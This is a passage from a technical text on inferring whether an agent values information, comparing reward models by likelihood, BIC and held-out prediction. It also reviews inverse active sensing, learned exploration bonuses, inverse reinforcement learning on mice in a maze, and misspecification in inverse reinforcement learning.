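The analyst picked the weights for this comparison in advance, which could understate how well a reward fits if its weight was a poor guess. With a weight of 0.33 points, the lit-screen reward predicts looking in 53% of all trials, the same share as in the data, and its log-likelihood rises from −46.8 to −41.5. The fit for information gain hardly improves, because its best weight is 0.97.

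A model with more free weights can always fit at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so the analyst should penalize each added weight. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard choice, subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of trials from the maximized log-likelihood for each fitted weight, which is 2.05 per weight for 60 trials.

| Model | Fitted weights | Log-likelihood | After the penalty |
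|---|---|---|---|
| World-state reward | 0 | −60.1 | −60.1 |
| Lit screen | 1 | −41.5 | −43.5 |
| Information gain | 1 | −32.3 | −34.4 |
| Lit screen and information gain | 2 | −32.2 | −36.3 |
| A separate rate of looking in each condition | 3 | −32.2 | −38.4 |

When the model contains both rewards, the fit gives 0.03 points to the lit screen and 0.90 to each nat, but the improvement in fit is smaller than the penalty for the extra weight. The last row uses the observed rates, so no model that assigns one rate to each condition can fit better. The information-gain model comes within 0.1 of that row.

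If the analyst also let the precision vary, the fit of the world-state reward would improve from −60.1 to −41.6, but only by setting c to 0, which describes an agent that chooses at random. It therefore helps to measure precision in a separate task, because an analyst who estimates it from the same choices can excuse the poor fit of almost any wrong reward by concluding that the agent is careless.

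A penalty is only a rough guide to how well a model will predict, but the analyst can test prediction directly by leaving some trials out of the fit. If the fit uses only the first two conditions, the best weight for the lit screen is 0.47, which predicts 14 looks in the 20 noise trials. Information gain predicts 3.6, and the agent looked 4 times. The two models' log-likelihoods differ by 2.2 on the fitted trials and by 10.7 on the noise trials.

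### Rivals that fit as well

So far the only rivals have been simple rewards. An agent may instead have learned a rule in training, "look when unsure", that it follows without wanting anything from the look. Suppose the rule makes the agent look with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(A + B × entropy)))

where A and B are fixed numbers. With A = −1.5 and B = 5, the rule gives 0.88, 0.53 and 0.18, the same as information gain. This is no coincidence. Information gain with weight w and precision c gives the same formula, with A = −0.3c and B = cw. No result from these three conditions could favour information gain over the rule, however many trials the analyst ran. The penalty does not help either, since each model has two numbers to fit if c is free.

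The two models differ when the conditions change, because the rule takes account of neither the price nor the quality of the look.

| New trial | Information gain | "Look when unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.5, price 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Belief 0.9, price 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Belief 0.5, price 0.3, screen right only 60% of the time | 0.20 | 0.88 |

The unreliable screen is the best test. It can provide only 0.020 nats of information, so an agent that values information should rarely pay for it, even though the agent is as uncertain as it can be. If the agent values information, 20 trials with the unreliable screen would favour that explanation by 24.2 on average, compared with 4.4 for 20 trials at the higher price and even odds. Five trials with the unreliable screen would be enough for an average lead of 6.

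A defender of the rule could reply that the agent had learned "look when unsure, if the screen is reliable and the penalty for looking is small". Each such reply adds a condition to the rule after the result is known, whereas information gain predicted all three rows without any change to its weight. The analyst can also test the agent with a source of information it never met in training, such as the window that replaces the sign in the two-door problem. If the rule has to be extended until it recommends looking whenever the expected information outweighs the penalty, the two explanations no longer make different predictions.

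A mistaken world-state agent is also hard to rule out. Suppose the agent wants only points but wrongly expects to bet on the bit later, winning 1.46 points if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Seeing the bit then adds 0.73 to its expected winnings at even odds, 0.15 at a belief of 0.9 and nothing on the noise screen. This model's log-likelihood is −34.8, only 2.5 below the best fit for information gain. For this reason, under the design rules, the experimenter offers the look after the game is over. The two explanations differ most when the agent is fairly sure, because the value of looking before a bet depends on the chance of being wrong, which falls faster than entropy does. At a belief of 0.9, the mistaken agent is predicted to look in 32% of trials, compared with 53% for one that values information.

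### Inferring how decision-makers gather evidence

*Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) describes the published method closest to this procedure. It applies to people who gather evidence before making a decision, such as doctors who order tests before naming a disease. The decision-maker has to finish before a deadline, such as a medical complication, that may arrive at any step. The chance of it arriving depends on the hidden disease and on the test, since some tests are riskier than others. If no complication has occurred yet, that is therefore evidence about the disease, and the method uses it when updating the belief.

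The model has weights for getting the decision right, for deciding in time and for the price of each test. It also has a label for the kind of strategy the person uses. One kind is optimal for the weights, another looks only one step ahead, and a third chooses tests to maximise information. The posterior probability of a label κ, a set of weights η and a precision ρ is

P(κ, η, ρ | data) ∝ P(κ) P(η | κ) P(ρ) × Π P(choice | belief, κ, η, ρ)

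The product runs over every test and decision in the record. An analyst who suspects that a doctor values knowledge for its own sake could give the information-maximising strategy some prior probability and check whether its posterior probability is higher.

Jarrett and van der Schaar demonstrated the method only on simulated agents. One agent weighed one kind of wrong decision at 0.75 and the opposite mistake at 0.25, and the posterior inferred from 300 of its decisions peaked at those values. In another case, a simulated hospital secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease. The method inferred a lower price weight for that test at this hospital, and about equal weights for the two tests in the rest of the network.

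Jarrett and van der Schaar's last example deliberately fits the wrong kind of strategy. The agent looked only one step ahead and demanded different levels of confidence for two diagnoses. The analysis assumed an optimal agent, so it interpreted the difference in confidence as a difference in how much each mistake mattered. They regard this as a useful description of the agent's effective priorities, provided the mismatch is not too large. They say a search over all the kinds of strategy would have identified the right one, but they don't show such a search.

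Their fits of optimal agents do not include a taste for information. In the hospital example, suppose a test often settles a question that has no effect on treatment. A doctor who likes to know will order it more often than the treatment justifies, and a fit without a belief-dependent reward can account for this only with a low price weight on the test, which a reader might mistake for a financial incentive. Adding a belief-dependent reward would fix this, and Jarrett and van der Schaar mention POMDPs with such rewards as an alternative. They hesitate because the standard solvers need a convex reward, and convexity may be hard to verify. Planning from the current belief only, as Thomas and colleagues do, avoids that requirement in small problems.

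### Exploration bonuses learned from demonstrations

Hussenot, Dadashi and colleagues (2020), in *Show me the Way*, learn the curiosity bonus from a demonstrator's behaviour instead of choosing a formula for it in advance. They argue that most artificial curiosity rewards novelty, while people and animals also explore out of habit, caution or fun. The method requires the analyst to already know the reward for the task. The bonus may depend on the demonstrator's whole history, because an explorer remembers what it has tried.

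The method has two stages. A network with a memory first learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from its history. It produces a score for each action, and the method treats these scores as the values Q of the actions. If Q is the value of acting optimally, the bonus is whatever remains after subtracting the task reward and the discounted value of what comes next:

B(h, a) = Q(h, a) − γ Q(h′, a′) − R(s, a)

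Here h′ is the history after action a, and a′ is the action the network predicts next. A second network learns to reproduce this number for the actions the demonstrator took. For other actions, it learns a fixed low value that the researchers set, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about them.

Hussenot and colleagues tested the method in a grid with N keys and N doors, where only one key opens one door. Every action except waiting gives a reward of −1, and opening the right door with the right key gives 100. The demonstrators were programs that the researchers wrote to explore in particular ways, not humans or animals. They report that the learned bonus captured the structure and style of the demonstrators' exploration and encouraged long-term planning in new grids.

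A bonus over histories can represent every belief-dependent reward, but fitting one does not show which reward the agent has. In the grid with five keys and five doors, a demonstrator that avoids repeating any of the 25 combinations may want novelty, or it may want to know which combination works. Either motive would give a bonus for an untried combination and none for one that has already failed, so an analyst who looked only at which actions received a bonus could not tell them apart.

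The size of the bonus could distinguish a reward for information gain from a reward for trying each combination once. If m combinations remain, the next attempt works with probability 1/m, and its expected information gain is 0.168 nats when m is 25, 0.500 when m is 5 and 0.693 when m is 2. When only one combination remains, the gain is 0 because the demonstrator already knows that it will work. The reward for trying each combination once stays the same throughout. The analyst could calculate the learned bonus in these situations and compare it with both patterns.

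That comparison can mislead because the calculated bonus may include terms that cancel over time. The first network learns only from differences between its scores, so adding the same number to every score for a given history leaves its predictions unchanged. If training happens to add the entropy H(b) to all the scores, the calculated bonus gains the cancelling term H(b) − γH(b′), and it could then track uncertainty even if the demonstrator did not care about it. It is safer to use the learned bonus to predict choices and compare those choices with the ones each named reward predicts.

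### Mice in a labyrinth

The studies with real animals use data from an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which mice spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice were thirsty and had water at one end of the maze. Another ten were not thirsty and had no water in the maze. All of them could go home at any time, and even the thirsty mice seemed to explore for reasons other than water.

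Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would look for one fixed reward for each place. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change during each trip. They model it as a sum of a few maps, each of which gives a value to every place, with weights that drift slowly over time:

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

The method fits the maps u and the weights α in turn, again assuming a Boltzmann-rational animal. For each group of mice, the researchers fitted the model to 80% of about 200 trips and tested it on the rest. It predicted the held-out trips far better than two methods with a fixed reward.

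For the thirsty mice, two maps were enough. One gave a high value to the water and the other to home, and home became more attractive after about six seconds. The best fit for the other mice also had two maps, one for home and one that the researchers named "explore" because it gave value to many places in the maze and a very low value to home. The explore map's weight was positive at the start of a trip, when the mice left home.

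Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the drifting weights with sudden switches between a few internal states, each with its own map of rewards. In their model, a mouse may switch states at each second. They fitted the model separately to each thirsty mouse, with an average of about 15,000 moves per mouse. Using more than three states typically did not improve the fit to held-out moves. Every mouse had one state in which it sought water, but the mice were in that state only 30 to 40% of the time.

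The other states covered exploration. Five mice divided their time about equally among the three states. The other five explored mostly in one state and only occasionally used the third, in which some of them favoured the junctions. The states lasted a while. For example, one mouse had a 93% chance per second of staying in the water-seeking state, so it stayed there for about 14 seconds on average.

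These models describe where the mice went and when. Every reward in them belongs to a place, and neither model includes what a mouse knows. If a place becomes less rewarding because the mouse has just explored it, the models can represent that change only as a different weight or a different state. Ashwood and colleagues leave the question of why the "explore" map has the form it does to future work.

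A simpler case shows how this could mislead. Suppose a mouse wants to know what is at the ends of two arms, and the contents change while it is away. It visits the arms alternately, starting with either one equally often. No fixed reward over places predicts its choices better than a coin toss. Drifting weights do no better, because all the trips share one set of weights, and at any given time half the mice are going left. A model that switches between a "left" state and a "right" state after every visit predicts every choice after the first, but it wrongly attributes to the mouse two alternating desires for places instead of a single wish to know. If the mouse could see into one arm through a window, the two explanations would again make different predictions.

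We can't conclude that the labyrinth mice wanted knowledge, because they may have been looking for food or a way out, or may have liked moving about. The choice of data also makes a wish to learn the maze harder to detect. Ashwood and colleagues excluded roughly the first 25 trips of each thirsty mouse, and Jha and colleagues excluded the first 20 minutes, because neither group was studying how the mice learned the maze. An animal that wanted to learn the layout would have been most active during those early periods. Exploration that continues after the mouse knows the maze is weak evidence for information gain about the rules, and fits better with checking for changes or with motives unrelated to knowledge.

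An analyst could add a belief class to these models fairly easily. One version would give each place a hidden state that may change while the mouse is elsewhere, so the mouse's uncertainty about a place grows with the time since its last visit. The extra reward would be the information gained by going back, with one weight and one rate of change to fit. If this model predicted held-out trips as well as the one with switching states, it would need far fewer parameters to do so, since every extra map needs a value for each of the 127 places.

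### When the right reward is missing

A fit always produces a best answer, even if every candidate is wrong. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm to keep it farther from her. If the robot's list of possible goals does not include distance from people, it attributes the push to a goal that is on the list and changes its behaviour in a way she did not intend. As with the observer of the Tiger agent, keeping track of uncertainty does not help, because the robot never checks whether any goal on its list is right.

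As a remedy, Bobu and colleagues propose having the robot judge how relevant a correction is to the goals it knows about, and learn less from corrections that none of those goals explains. This reduced unintended learning in a study with people and a real robot arm. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the approach to demonstrations of whole movements.

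The same check works in the looking experiment. Suppose the analyst had considered only the world-state reward and the lit screen. The lit screen would fit better, with a log-likelihood of −41.5, and its small, plausible weight of 0.33 would give no sign of a problem. But a coin toss gives −41.6, and using the observed rate for each condition gives −32.2. Three separate rates fit better than the best single rate by 9.2. If the agent had really looked at the same rate in every condition, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about 1 experiment in 10,000. This is strong evidence that the list lacks the right explanation, but it doesn't identify that explanation.

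The missing piece may also be in the model of how a reward leads to choices. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analysed the common assumptions, including optimality and Boltzmann rationality, and concluded that very mild errors in them can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had earlier examined exactly which errors each assumption can tolerate.

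For example, this could make an agent seem to value knowledge when it doesn't. Suppose an agent cares only about points but presses the wrong button in 1% of trials. The analyst offers it a look at an even-odds bit for 3 points, and it looks once in 100 trials. At a precision of 5, the Boltzmann formula gives an agent with no interest in the bit a probability of about 3 in 10 million of looking. To explain a rate of 1%, the fitted value of the bit has to be 2.1 points, or 3 points per nat. The 1% error rate therefore makes an agent with no interest in information seem to value it three times as much as the agent in the looking experiment does.

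Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews attempts to make the assumptions more realistic. Some researchers have added known human tendencies, such as an aversion to risk or a preference for rewards that come soon. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong assumptions led to large errors, which shrank as the assumptions improved. Others have tried to learn the model of choice from data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that learning it together with the reward, from one stream of behaviour, always allows degenerate solutions if the method favours the simplest combination. Freedman and colleagues found that errors about which options a person has are catastrophic in some cases. For example, an agent that doesn't know it can decline to look will look every time and seem to value information highly.

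These results concern the model of choice, but they affect the search for belief-dependent rewards because the evidence for such a reward is usually a small number of surprising choices. The analyst can measure some of the errors separately. To measure slips, the analyst can offer the agent looks at a noise screen that require it to give up so much that no goal on the list would justify accepting. The rate at which the agent accepts anyway estimates how often it presses the wrong button, and the analyst can build that rate into every model before comparing them.
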